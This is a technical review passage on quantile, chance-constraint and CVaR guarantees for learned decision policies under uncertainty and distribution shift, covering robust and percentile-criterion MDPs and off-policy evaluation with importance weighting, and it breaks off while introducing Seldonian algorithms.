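# Quantile and chance-constraint guarantees for learned decision policies under uncertainty and distribution shift

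## What a probability guarantee on reward says

A decision policy is a rule that maps what a decision-maker observes to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Examples include a hospital's dosing chart and the software that steers a delivery robot. Many policies are now learned by an algorithm that searches recorded decisions and their results, or runs trials in a simulator, and returns the rule with the best average score. But a good average can hide rare disasters, and conditions may have changed since the data were recorded. Researchers in operations research, control engineering, statistics and machine learning have therefore worked on guarantees that the reward will be at least r with probability at least 1−α, where r is a threshold and α is the permitted probability of a bad outcome, such as 5%. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "probability", which can refer to several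 different things.

Reward is a number that measures how well a decision turned out, such as profit, years of healthy life, or a cost with its sign reversed. Some decisions stand alone, such as the choice of a treatment for one patient. In a sequential task, rewards accumulate over many steps, and their total over one run is the return. The usual model for such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after an action. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with an online shop. The state describes the customer and the contents of the cart, the action is the next product to suggest, and the return is the profit at checkout. Two customers in the same starting state can respond differently to the same suggestions, so the return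 under a fixed policy is random. A probability guarantee concerns the distribution of R, the random reward from a single decision or the random return from a whole run.

### Quantiles and chance constraints

The α-quantile of reward is the smallest value that reward falls at or below with probability at least α. If 1,000 equally likely outcomes are ranked from worst to best, the 5% quantile is the 50th. In finance, this quantile is called value at risk (VaR). A chance constraint requires a specified bad event to have probability at most α. Here the bad event is reward falling below r, so the constraint is P(R < r) ≤ α.

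"The α-quantile is at least r" and "reward falls below r with probability at most α" express the same requirement, with one exception. If the quantile of the reward R is at least r, then P(R ≤ t) is less than α for every t below r, and letting t rise towards r shows that P(R < r) is at most α. Conversely, if P(R < r) is strictly less than α, then so is P(R ≤ t) for every t below r, and the quantile is at least r. The exception is when P(R < r) equals α exactly, because the quantile may then be below r. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) treats the quantile as an interval and takes its upper end as the value at risk, which is the largest value that reward meets or exceeds with probability at least 1−α. This convention makes the equivalence exact. It also matters whether the bad event is "below r" or "at or below r", since a policy whose reward is always 3 falls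 below 3 with probability zero but is at or below 3 with probability one.

Much of the literature measures losses, whereas this account measures rewards, so the bad tail in that literature is the upper one. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) states the general problem as minimizing a cost subject to P(f(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1−ε, where x is the decision and ξ the uncertain quantity, and treats a single such constraint as a bound on the value at risk of f. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same conversion for the accumulated cost of a run. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) describes a version with the threshold in the objective, which for rewards means fixing α and maximizing r.

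When chance constraints are set separately, the probability that at least one fails can be much higher than the probability allowed for each. If ten constraints each allow a 5% chance of violation, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 50%, which occurs when the failures never coincide. Guaranteeing that all ten hold together with probability 95% requires either a single joint constraint or a much smaller allowance for each, such as 0.5%.

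### Two policies compared

Policy A pays 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 otherwise. Policy B always pays 3. The ranking depends on the yardstick.

| Yardstick | Policy A | Policy B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5 | 3 | A |
| 10% quantile | 10 | 3 | A |
| 4% quantile | −100 | 3 | B |
| 10% CVaR | −45 | 3 | B |

The last row shows the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For A, the worst 10% consists of the 5% of outcomes at −100 and another 5% at 10, which average −45. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) developed a portfolio optimization method based on CVaR.

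For rewards, it is the largest value, over all t, of t − E[max(t − R, 0)]/α. This formula holds for every distribution and is adapted from the version for losses in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026). For A at α = 0.1, the best t is 10. The expected shortfall below 10 is 0.05 × 110 = 5.5, so the result is 10 − 5.5/0.1 = −45. A common shortcut takes the mean of all outcomes at or below the α-quantile, but *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out that this breaks down when a lump of probability sits at the quantile, as it does for A. A's 10% quantile is 10 and every outcome is at or below 10, so the shortcut gives the plain mean, 4.5.

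The example shows two weaknesses of quantiles. First, they do not depend on the size of the worst outcomes. If A's bad outcome were −1,000,000 instead of −100, its 10% quantile would still be 10, so choosing the policy with the best quantile puts no limit on losses beyond it. Second, a quantile can jump when the level changes slightly. A's quantile is −100 at any level up to and including 5%, and 10 at any higher level. (The exception about ties applies at exactly 5%, because A falls below 10 with probability exactly 5%. This satisfies the chance constraint, although the quantile as first defined is −100.) Hardly anyone could defend 4% over 6% as the right permitted risk in most applications, yet A's quantile is −100 at 4% and 10 at 6%. The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) has an insurance loss whose value at risk moves from 3 to 4 when the level moves from 0.95 to 0.950001.

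Quantiles can also penalize diversification. With a permitted risk of 6%, the relevant quantile for a single run of A is 10. If the stake is split over two independent runs and the results are averaged, the mean is still 4.5, but the chance of at least one failure is 9.75%, so the 6% quantile drops to −45. CVaR at the same level improves from about −82 to about −47, as most people would expect from spreading a risk.

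The quantile is still the right measure for some problems. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a self-driving car company that needs to guarantee a probability of accidents. If the bad event either happens or doesn't, its probability is what matters, because there is no range of bad outcomes to average. CVaR can still serve as a stricter test. The average of the worst outcomes is never higher than the quantile, so a policy whose CVaR is at least r also has a quantile of at least r. However, this test rejects some policies that meet the chance constraint. Policy A, for example, fails any 10% CVaR requirement above −45, though it earns a reward of 10 on 95% of runs.

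In an MDP, a policy that looks only at the current state can maximize average return, but Hau and colleagues note that such a policy is generally not optimal for quantiles. Suppose the target is a return of 10 and one step remains. A policy that has collected 9 should take a sure reward of 1, while one that has collected 4 can reach the target only by gambling. The state may be the same in both cases, so the policy has to keep track of what has happened so far.

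### What the probability is taken over

"With probability 95%" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what is random. In the comparison of A and B, the policy and the probabilities were known, and only the result of a run was random.

The probabilities are usually unknown and have to be estimated from a sample of data, which can be misleading. Someone who runs policy A 20 times sees no failure with probability 0.95²⁰, about 36%, and might then certify it as nearly safe. A guarantee computed from data therefore needs a second probability, the confidence level 1−δ, which is the probability over the data that the computed bound is true. The full guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−δ over the data, the policy's chance of failure is at most α. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) make the same distinction in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*,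 with an outer probability over the N samples that shape a decision and an inner one over a fresh draw that tests it. More data can shrink δ, but it doesn't make a given policy safer. If a single number is needed, the chance of failure over both the data and the fresh draw is at most α + δ.

The model may be uncertain even after all the data are in, and a Bayesian analyst expresses this as a probability distribution over models. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues separate this from chance in the outcome with two thought experiments. In the first, the experimenter picks a single MDP and runs a fixed policy on it many times. The spread of the returns is called internal uncertainty. In the second, the experimenter draws many MDPs, runs the policy repeatedly on each, and records the average return for each. The spread of those averages is called parametric uncertainty. The difference matters when a policy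 is run repeatedly. If every plausible model has a 5% failure rate, a single run succeeds with probability 95%, and the policy fails about five times in 100 runs. If 5% of the models always produce a failure and the rest never do, a single run still succeeds with probability 95%, but the policy fails in either all 100 runs or none, so averaging over runs does not reduce this risk.

A probability over environments is calculated the same way but means something different. A robot that works in 95% of apartments may fail every day in one of the others, and the average is little help to the customer who lives there. But the apartments exist, so an engineer can sample them. A distribution over models describes the analyst's uncertainty about a single environment, and sampling from it cannot show whether it is a good description.

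A guarantee against attack has to hold for every alteration within some permitted set, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose a policy fails on one camera image in a million. Its failure probability is one in a million when the images occur naturally, but an adversary who can choose the image can make the policy fail at will. "Probability" in such a guarantee therefore refers only to whatever randomness remains, for instance in the policy's own choice of action.

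A confidence interval for a policy's mean reward describes uncertainty about the mean due to limited data, but people often read it as a range of likely outcomes. After 10,000 runs of policy A, a 95% confidence interval for its mean would typically stretch from about 4.0 to 5.0. Each run yields either 10 or −100, so no outcome falls in that range, and a million more runs would only narrow the interval. Another policy yields 450 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. Its mean is also 4.5, its interval after 10,000 runs is roughly 3.6 to 5.4, and 99% of its outcomes lie below the interval's lower end. A 95% confidence interval for the mean therefore doesn't show where 95% of outcomes lie. A claim about outcomes requires an estimate of the failure probability or of the quantile itself.

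### Carrying a guarantee into a changed world

So far we have assumed that the policy faces the same distribution that produced the data. Under distribution shift, it faces a new distribution q that differs from the old one, p. Here x is the case (the patient, the camera image) and y is what the policy has to predict or influence. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of shift, according to which part of the distribution changes.

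- Covariate shift: q(x) differs from p(x), while y given x stays the same. Different cases arise, but each action has the same effect in a given case as before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) offers the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.
- Concept shift, or concept drift: y given x changes, while the mix of cases stays the same. A bacterium becomes resistant, and a drug that used to cure a given patient no longer does.
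- Label shift, or prior probability shift: the frequency of each y changes, while x given y stays the same. A disease spreads, but its symptoms don't change.

Label shift changes the mix of cases, which can also change how likely a person with a given test result is to be sick. For example, if a test flags 90% of sick people and 9% of healthy ones, a person who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being sick when 1% of the population is sick, and about a 53% chance when 10% is. A rule for treating people who test positive therefore has quite different results after the shift, even though neither the test nor the disease has changed.

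*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) criticizes most robust policy-learning methods because they guard against changes in cases and outcomes jointly. If only the outcomes can change, these methods also guard against changes that cannot occur, and the resulting policy is worse than it needs to be.

Two simple rules carry a guarantee from p to q, one for each of two measures of distance. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines it. "Reward falls below r" is one event. So if the distance is at most η, the probability of that event rises by at most η:

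q(R < r) ≤ p(R < r) + η.

With η = 0.03, a 5% failure probability becomes at most 8%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* relates η to Huber's contamination model, in which a fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary other source. Replacing 3% of cases with arbitrary others gives a distance of at most 0.03. If all the replacements fail, the failure probability is 0.97 × 5% + 3% = 7.85%. It reaches 8% if the shift takes probability only from cases that used to succeed.

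The density ratio compares the distributions outcome by outcome. Suppose no outcome is more than B times as likely under q as under p. Adding up over all the outcomes in which reward falls below r gives

q(R < r) ≤ B × p(R < r).

With B = 3, a failure probability of 5% becomes at most 15%. Under covariate shift only the cases need checking, since the probability of an outcome given the case appears in both distributions and cancels from the ratio. (The same kind of ratio, taken between two policies, is the importance weight that evaluators use on old records.)

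Under these bounds, a shift of 0.03 in total variation can raise policy A's failure probability to at most 8%, so its 10% quantile is still 10. A shift with density ratio 3 can raise the failure probability to 15%, which would lower the 10% quantile to −100.

These rules also give the failure probability a designer must require before the shift to keep it within α afterwards: at most α − η under a total variation limit, or at most α/B under a density-ratio limit. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) uses this kind of tightening for linear systems with random disturbances. It replaces a chance constraint that must hold for every nearby distribution with a stricter ordinary one, which is easier to compute but more conservative.

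The two rules give very different results for small risks. Division always permits some risk before the shift, but subtraction permits none if η is larger than α, because even a policy that never failed before the shift might fail too often after it. Heinlein and colleagues compared measures of distance on a set of 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each measure, they chose the central distribution that covered all 25 with the smallest radius, then calculated how much risk a designer could permit under it while keeping the risk within 1% under all 25. With the density ratio, B was 2.05 and the permitted risk was 0.49%. With total variation, the radius was 0.24 and the permitted risk was zero, as it was with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of distance. The order reverses at larger risks, and in their example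 the density ratio gave the best result only for permitted risks below about 40%.

A weakness of the density ratio is that it may be infinite. For a finite bound B to exist, anything possible under q must also be possible under p, and the tails of p must be heavy enough. If p is normal with standard deviation 2 and q is normal with the same mean and standard deviation 1, then B is 2. If the two are swapped, no finite B exists, because p increasingly under-represents values further from the mean. Total variation can still be small when q includes events that were impossible under p, provided they are rare.

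CVaR is also a guarantee of this second sort. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives its dual form, in which CVaR at level α is the lowest mean reward possible when the probability of each outcome can grow by a factor of at most 1/α. At α = 10% the factor is ten, so policy A's failure probability can rise from 5% to 50%. The mean is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, the figure in the table. A bound on CVaR is therefore also a bound on average reward in every world whose density ratio to the original is at most 1/α.

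The original data don't determine η or B. Each must be assumed or estimated from observations of the new world, and a guarantee after a shift is only as reliable as that value. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) studies how to measure the shift itself, and bounds a model's error after the shift by its error before plus a measure of how far cases and labels have moved. The value matters more in long tasks because per-step errors accumulate. If each transition probability can be off by a factor of 1.1, the ratio for a run of 50 steps can reach 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Multiplying a 5% failure probability by 117 gives a bound above 100%, which provides no information. Total variation errors add across steps instead of multiplying, so an error of 0.001 per step gives at most 0.05 over the same run, but that can still double a failure probability of 5%.

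## Planning with estimated transition probabilities

A planner usually has to estimate transition probabilities from records, and errors in those estimates can build up over a long task even if the world never changes. Machine replacement is a standard example. A machine wears out in stages, and each week its owner either keeps running it or pays for a repair. The transition probabilities describe how fast it wears, and the owner of a new type of machine may have only a few weeks of records. Delage and Mannor (2010) studied planning with uncertain transition probabilities in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021) reuse their machine-repair test problem in *Policy Based Branch and Bound*.

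In a version with only one stage of wear, a machine earns 10 a week, and each breakdown costs 100, including an immediate replacement. Weekly servicing would prevent breakdowns and leave a sure profit of 4 a week. The machine has run for 19 weeks without a breakdown. If the owner started with a uniform prior on the weekly breakdown probability p, Bayes' rule gives the posterior distribution Beta(1,20), under which p exceeds x with probability (1−x)²⁰. The mean of p is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so running without servicing earns about 5.2 a week on average, more than servicing does. But there is a 20% chance that p is above 7.7%, in which case the expected weekly profit without servicing is below 2.3. An owner who wants the highest expected profit that can be assured with 80% probability should therefore pay for servicing.

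Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion states this preference for any MDP. Choose the policy π and the largest number y for which

Pr( E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ | π, M ] ≥ y ) ≥ 1−δ.

Here M is the unknown model, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The expectation averages over runs under one model, and the outer probability is over the posterior on models. In the example, measured by weekly profit, δ = 20% gives y = 2.3 for running and y = 4 for servicing.

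The criterion protects against a wrong model but not against bad luck within a run. If the owner knew that p was exactly 2%, the expected profit and y would both be 8 at every δ, but one week in 50 would still end in a loss of 90. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that the criterion is appropriate when an organization adds up results over many similar problems, such as the inventory costs of many supply items, because luck then largely averages out. The owner of a single machine would need a constraint on the return within a run.

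### Why the general problem is hard

In an ordinary MDP, a planner can assign each state a value and pick the action with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. This breaks down when several models are possible, because a state has a different value under each of them and the planner must commit to one policy without knowing which is true. The best action at one stage of wear then depends on which models the actions at other stages already handle badly. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz point out that this alone makes the problem NP-hard, even for a planner who cares only about the average over models. (No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.)

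The quantile lets the policy do badly on a fraction δ of the models, so the planner also has to choose which models those are. With 100 equally likely models and δ = 5%, there are about 75 million ways to pick five. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz write the problem for a finite list of models as a mixed-integer program, with extra binary variables for the models. Steimle et al. (2021) report in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* that exact methods of this type for planning across several models had been limited to small MDPs.

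One important special case is tractable. Suppose that the planner knows the transition probabilities, and that the uncertain rewards have a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean vector m and covariance matrix Σ. Each policy then has a known x(s,a), the discounted number of times it is expected to take action a in state s. Its expected return is the sum of x(s,a) times the reward r(s,a), and a weighted sum of jointly normal variables is normal. The δ-quantile of expected return is therefore

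mᵀx − z √(xᵀΣx),

where z is 1.645 for δ = 5%. The possible values of x satisfy a set of linear equations, and for δ up to one half the maximization is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves efficiently. The best policy may randomize. If two actions each have an expected reward of 10 with an independent standard error of 2, either one alone has a 5% quantile of 6.7, while choosing between them by coin flip gives 7.7.

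A planner who knows only the mean m and covariance Σ can drop the normal assumption. Replacing z with √((1−δ)/δ), which is 4.36 at δ = 5%, gives a guarantee that holds for every distribution with those moments. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) shows that these moment-based planning problems are still second-order cone programs when rewards can take any value, and applies its methods to machine replacement. The problems become much harder when rewards must be nonnegative.

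Uncertain transitions are harder to handle because an error at one step changes which states come later, so the return is not linear in the probabilities. Delage and Mannor assume Dirichlet posteriors, the usual distributions for a list of unknown probabilities, whose parameters act like counts of past outcomes. They approximate the posterior mean of the expected return with a second-order expansion and choose the policy that maximizes this approximation. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues state the result, this policy falls short of the best possible y by an amount of order 1/√(δN), where N is the smallest number of observations for any state-action pair.

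That bound is weakest when data are scarce, which is when the owner of a new machine most needs it. The approximate objective does not contain δ, so the method returns the same policy for a 1% risk as for a 20% risk, and it works only once there are enough data for the plausible models to be similar. A single rarely tried action, such as repairing a machine that is hardly worn, weakens the bound for the whole problem. The objective is also non-convex, so a search can stop at a local optimum, although Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that global optimization methods found useful policies in Delage and Mannor's experiments.

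Changing the criterion can also avoid the hardness. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a proposal by Chen and Bowling to judge a policy on a model picked at random from the k worst for it among N hypothetical draws from the posterior. With suitable k and N, this criterion approximates CVaR over models, for which efficient approximation is possible if the horizon is fixed. A lower bound on this CVaR is also a valid but cautious y.

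### Planning for the worst plausible model

Most later work uses robust optimization instead. The planner builds an ambiguity set that contains the true model with probability at least 1−δ, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected return, y, over that set. If the true model is in the set, the policy's true expected return is at least y, so this guarantee holds with probability at least 1−δ. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) proves this for ambiguity sets of any shape.

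The same argument applies outside MDPs. If a constraint holds for every value in a set, and the uncertain quantity falls in that set with probability at least 1−δ, the constraint holds with at least that probability. Planning with a single estimate lacks this protection because optimization tends to leave no slack in the constraint. In an example from Delage's *A short introduction to robust optimization*, a drug manufacturer's most profitable plan extracts 8.78 g of an active agent and uses all of it. If the yield is 2% lower than estimated, the plan is 0.18 g short.

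However, the uncertainty set doesn't have to contain the true values. The classic example is Bertsimas and Sim's budget of uncertainty (2004). Suppose 100 machines each contribute a profit of 10, plus or minus at most 2, with independent and symmetric errors. Protecting against the worst case for all of them would guarantee a total of only 800. Bertsimas and Sim protect against the worst case for some number Γ of the errors, and show that the chance of a violation is at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)), where n is the number of uncertain terms. With Γ = 25, the planner can promise a total of 950 with a failure probability of at most 4.4%.

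Suppose that every error is either +2 or −2, with equal probability. All 100 machines are then off by the full amount, so the true errors never lie in a set that allows only 25 such deviations. The guarantee still holds, and the actual chance of falling below 950 is about 0.6%. However, the guarantee requires the errors to be independent. If all the machines came from one batch and shared the same error, the total would be 800 half the time.

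Robust MDPs are themselves NP-hard for general ambiguity sets. The usual remedy is rectangularity, which means that the set consists of a separate set U(s,a) of transition probabilities for each state and action, and that any combination of members is allowed. The planner can then return to working state by state, with the robust Bellman update:

v(s) ← maxₐ min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′) ].

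For each action, the inner step finds the transition probabilities that give the lowest value, and the outer step picks the action whose lowest value is highest. The worst-case probabilities at one state do not restrict those at any other, so minimizing separately at each state gives the overall worst case. Each update over all states multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge.

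Rectangularity makes the robust plan pessimistic. If each of ten stages of wear independently had a 5% chance of being as bad as the edge of its set, all ten would be that bad about once in ten trillion cases, but the robust plan is optimized for that case. The separate sets must also be wide for all of them to contain the true probabilities at once. With ten states, two actions and δ = 5%, the standard calculation allows each set a failure probability of only 0.25%. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz avoid rectangularity by using a joint list of models, in which errors can be correlated in any way, but this requires solving the mixed-integer program. Robust MDPs are still used for maintenance. *A data-driven robust approach to a problem of optimal replacement in maintenance* (Shahri Majarshin, Marandi and colleagues, 2025) applies them to machine replacement.

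### How much a credible region gives away

Many robust planners use a Bayesian credible region as the ambiguity set. This region, typically a ball around the posterior mean, holds 1−δ of the posterior probability. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) shows how wasteful this can be, using an example small enough to check by hand. A single step leads to one of three final states, with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior on the three probabilities is Dirichlet(10,10,1), and δ = 0.2.

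From 100 posterior samples, Lobo and colleagues obtained a ball of radius 0.277, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities. The worst model in the ball moves half of that, about 0.14, from a good outcome to the bad one. This raises the bad outcome's probability from about 0.04 to 0.18, and the expected reward is then 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.18 = 0.025. (The posterior mean is really 0.048, and without the rounding the result is about 0.017.)

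The exact guarantee can be computed without an uncertainty set. The expected reward is 0.25 − 1.25p, where p is the probability of the bad outcome and follows the same Beta(1,20) distribution as the machine's breakdown probability. Since p is below 0.0773 with probability 80%, the best possible guarantee at that level is 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.0773 = 0.153. Lobo and colleagues report 0.17, which is slightly too high because the posterior probability that the expected reward is at least 0.17 is only about 73%. The correction does not affect their conclusion, since 0.153 is still about six times 0.025.

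The credible region's guarantee holds with probability 98%, although the target was 80%. The excess comes from the shape of the ball. Most of the posterior uncertainty is about how the good outcomes divide between the first two states, which doesn't matter because both yield 0.25. The ball has to be wide enough to cover that uncertainty, and the worst-case calculation then uses the full width to make the bad outcome more likely. A set defined only by "p is at most 0.0773" also contains the truth with probability 80%, and its worst member gives the exact answer. Even a set containing a single model with p = 0.0773 gives a valid guarantee of 0.153, though it has zero probability of containing the true model.

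Shaping the set well cannot remove all the risk. A Dirichlet posterior does not completely rule out any transition probabilities, so as δ approaches zero, the guarantee in this example falls towards −1, the reward if the bad outcome were certain.

### Smaller sets and better policies

Behzadian and colleagues prove that the loss from planning with an ambiguity set is at most its largest span divided by 1−γ, where the span is how much the expected value of the next step can vary within the set. The set's volume matters much less. Their algorithm therefore reshapes the ball by giving more weight to errors in the transitions that most affect value, which makes the set narrow in those directions and wide in the others. On the same Dirichlet example, they report that this raised the guarantee from −0.06 for their plain ball to 0.16. The 0.16 guarantee is also slightly above the exact quantile,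 and holds with a probability of about 78%.

Lobo and colleagues plan without the explicit set. For each state and action, their update computes the expected value of the next step under every model sampled from the posterior and takes a low quantile of the results. The planner then chooses the action with the highest quantile. In the Dirichlet example, this is the exact calculation. In an MDP with S states, using the level δ/S in each state gives a valid lower bound on the percentile criterion. The solution is not exact because the method still ignores correlations between states and actions.

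The update is equivalent to a robust MDP whose ambiguity sets depend on the values being computed. These sets can be much smaller than credible regions, which have to work for every possible value function at once. With plentiful data and an approximately normal posterior, any credible region is larger than these sets in at least one direction, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of states. At the 5% level, the factor is about 1.9 for five states and 5 for fifty.

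The test problems were a swimmer crossing a river (5 states), inventory management (30 states) and pest control (50 states, in two versions with different numbers of posterior samples). The table shows the 5% quantile of each policy's expected return over held-out models, averaged over training sets. Higher is better. The pest control values are negative, so the best one is closest to zero.

| Method | River | Inventory | Pests, small | Pests |
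|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile update | 68.5 | 458.0 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Credible region, reshaped | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Credible region, plain | 67.3 | 369.7 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 460.6 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding sets | 51.5 | 0.0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

Compared with the plain credible region, the quantile update improved the inventory result by 24% and cut losses in the two versions of pest control by 45% and 24%. Reshaping the region achieved nearly all of the gain in inventory but much less of it in pest control. The differences on the river are within the error margins. The Hoeffding sets, which come from a general-purpose statistical inequality, did worst throughout. The soft-robust method gives weight to average performance and offers no probability guarantee, but it had the best inventory result by a small margin, and at δ = 30% it beat the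 quantile update on the river and in one version of pest control.

These tests can't show whether the guarantees would hold for a real river or warehouse, because the held-out models came from the same posterior as the training models. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that Bayesian methods are often criticized for needing a correct prior, and the Dirichlet example shows how much the prior can matter. With a uniform prior, Dirichlet(10,10,1) is the posterior after 18 observed transitions, nine to each good state and none to the bad one. Switching to the Jeffreys prior, another common default that starts each outcome with a count of one half instead of one, raises the 80% guarantee from 0.153 to about 0.196. A classical confidence bound, which uses no prior, gives 0.143. When the bad outcome has never been observed, the choice among these methods can change the guarantee by more than a third.

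## Testing a new policy on records of an old one

Many organizations have no model they trust and can't try an unproven policy on patients or customers, but they do have a log of decisions made under an earlier rule, called the behaviour policy. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have worked out when they can use such a log to certify a different policy before anyone has run it.

### Reweighting the records

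Suppose a website shows each visitor ad A with probability 0.9 and ad B with probability 0.1, and its owner wants to know what the click rate would be if these probabilities were reversed. In 1,000 recorded visits, 900 people saw A and 18 of them clicked, while 100 saw B and 4 clicked. Importance weighting multiplies each recorded reward by the probability of the action under the new policy, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The weight is 1/9 for A and 9 for B, so the estimate is (18 × 1/9 + 4 × 9)/1,000 = 3.8%. This equals the new policy's click rate if A's click rate is 2% and B's is 4%.

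To see why this works in general, let b(a|x) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in case x, π(a|x) the probability under the new policy, and r(x,a) the mean reward. The weighted reward then has the mean

Σ b(a|x) × [π(a|x)/b(a|x)] × r(x,a) = Σ π(a|x) r(x,a),

where the sums run over actions. The right-hand side is the new policy's mean reward. The cancellation requires overlap, meaning that b(a|x) is positive wherever π(a|x) is. If the site had never shown ad B, no weighting could reveal how people respond to it.

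The estimate is right on average but can be noisy. One more click on B would have moved it from 3.8% to 4.7%, while one more click on A would have moved it by about 0.01 percentage points.

In a sequential task, the probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel from the ratio, and the weight of a run is the product of π/b over its steps. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to estimate how a machine wears out or how a patient responds, but does need the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Software can log these probabilities. Doctors don't record the probability with which they chose a drug, so it has to be estimated, and the bounds below don't cover the error this introduces.

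Multiplying ratios over many steps can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the behaviour policy picks one of two actions by coin flip at each of 20 steps, and the new policy is deterministic. A recorded run that agrees with the new policy at every step has weight 2²⁰, about a million, and every other run has weight zero. With 1,000 records, the chance that at least one agrees is about 0.1%, so the estimate is almost certainly zero, whatever the new policy's true value.

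Smaller changes are easier to evaluate. If the new policy picks one action with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the mean squared weight is 1.04 per step. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 runs of 20 steps are as informative as about 460 runs of the new policy, but 1,000 runs of 100 steps are only as informative as about 20.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem at two banks whose websites showed visitors one of several offers. One bank had 12 offers and about 4 million visits, and a random policy chose the offer on 250,000 of them. The new policy chose its preferred offer with probability 0.9. If the random policy treated all 12 offers equally, a visit on which it showed the preferred offer has weight 10.8, and two such visits by the same person together have weight 117. The team left the other 10% of choices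 to chance because a policy closer to the random one is easier to evaluate, though it also earns less.

They usually weight each reward separately, using only the actions taken up to that point, since later actions can't affect an earlier reward. In the coin-flip example, the first reward then has a weight of at most 2 instead of a million. The estimate is still right on average but varies less.

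### Exact and approximate bounds

An estimate alone doesn't justify approval, so the evaluator computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's mean return. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. If n independent values lie between 0 and c, then with probability at least 1−δ their true mean is at least

sample mean − c √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 1,000 returns between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the amount subtracted is about 0.04. If weights can reach 100, then c = 100 and the amount rises to about 3.9. A bound this loose is useless because the true mean cannot be above 1.

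When returns are never negative, the evaluator can avoid part of the loss by capping every weighted return at 10. Capping cannot raise the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the capped values is also a lower bound on the original mean. The amount subtracted falls to 0.39, but the bound ignores whatever lay above the cap. The evaluator has to choose the cap without looking at the test data.

Theocharous and colleagues compare three ways to compute the bound. The first is a concentration inequality, which guarantees an error probability of at most δ for any number of records. They use one that handles large weights better than Hoeffding's. The second, Student's t-test, subtracts about 1.65 standard errors from the sample mean when δ = 0.05 and n is large. If 1,000 weighted returns have a standard deviation of 2, that comes to about 0.10. The test assumes that the sample mean is normally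 distributed, which is only approximately true. The third, the bootstrap, resamples the recorded data many times, with replacement, and uses the spread of the resampled means. It is also approximate, because it treats the recorded values as if they were the whole distribution.

The team tested all three on a skewed distribution resembling weighted returns, using 20 to 2,000 samples, 100,000 trials and a δ of 5%. The concentration bound was never wrong, which shows how conservative it is. The t-test's error rate was below 5% and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout.

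That result is reassuring for lower bounds on reward, but the skew has the opposite effect on an upper bound on harm. Suppose the weighted harm is 100 in one record out of 1,000 on average and zero in the rest, so that its mean is 0.1. A sample of 1,000 records then has a 37% chance of containing no harm. When that happens, the sample mean and standard deviation are both zero, and the t-test gives an upper bound of zero. Its error rate is therefore at least 37% instead of the intended 5%.

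### Split, select, test

An evaluator can certify a policy that someone else proposes, but usually the same data have to produce the proposal too. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, set out a framework for this, later published in *Science* as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

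Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1−δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns, and g is a user-defined measure of undesirable behaviour that is positive when a policy is unacceptable. The usual design has three steps.

1. Divide the records at random into two parts. Theocharous and colleagues put one fifth in the first part and four fifths in the second.
2. Use the first part to search for a single candidate policy. The search favors policies that look likely to pass the coming test.
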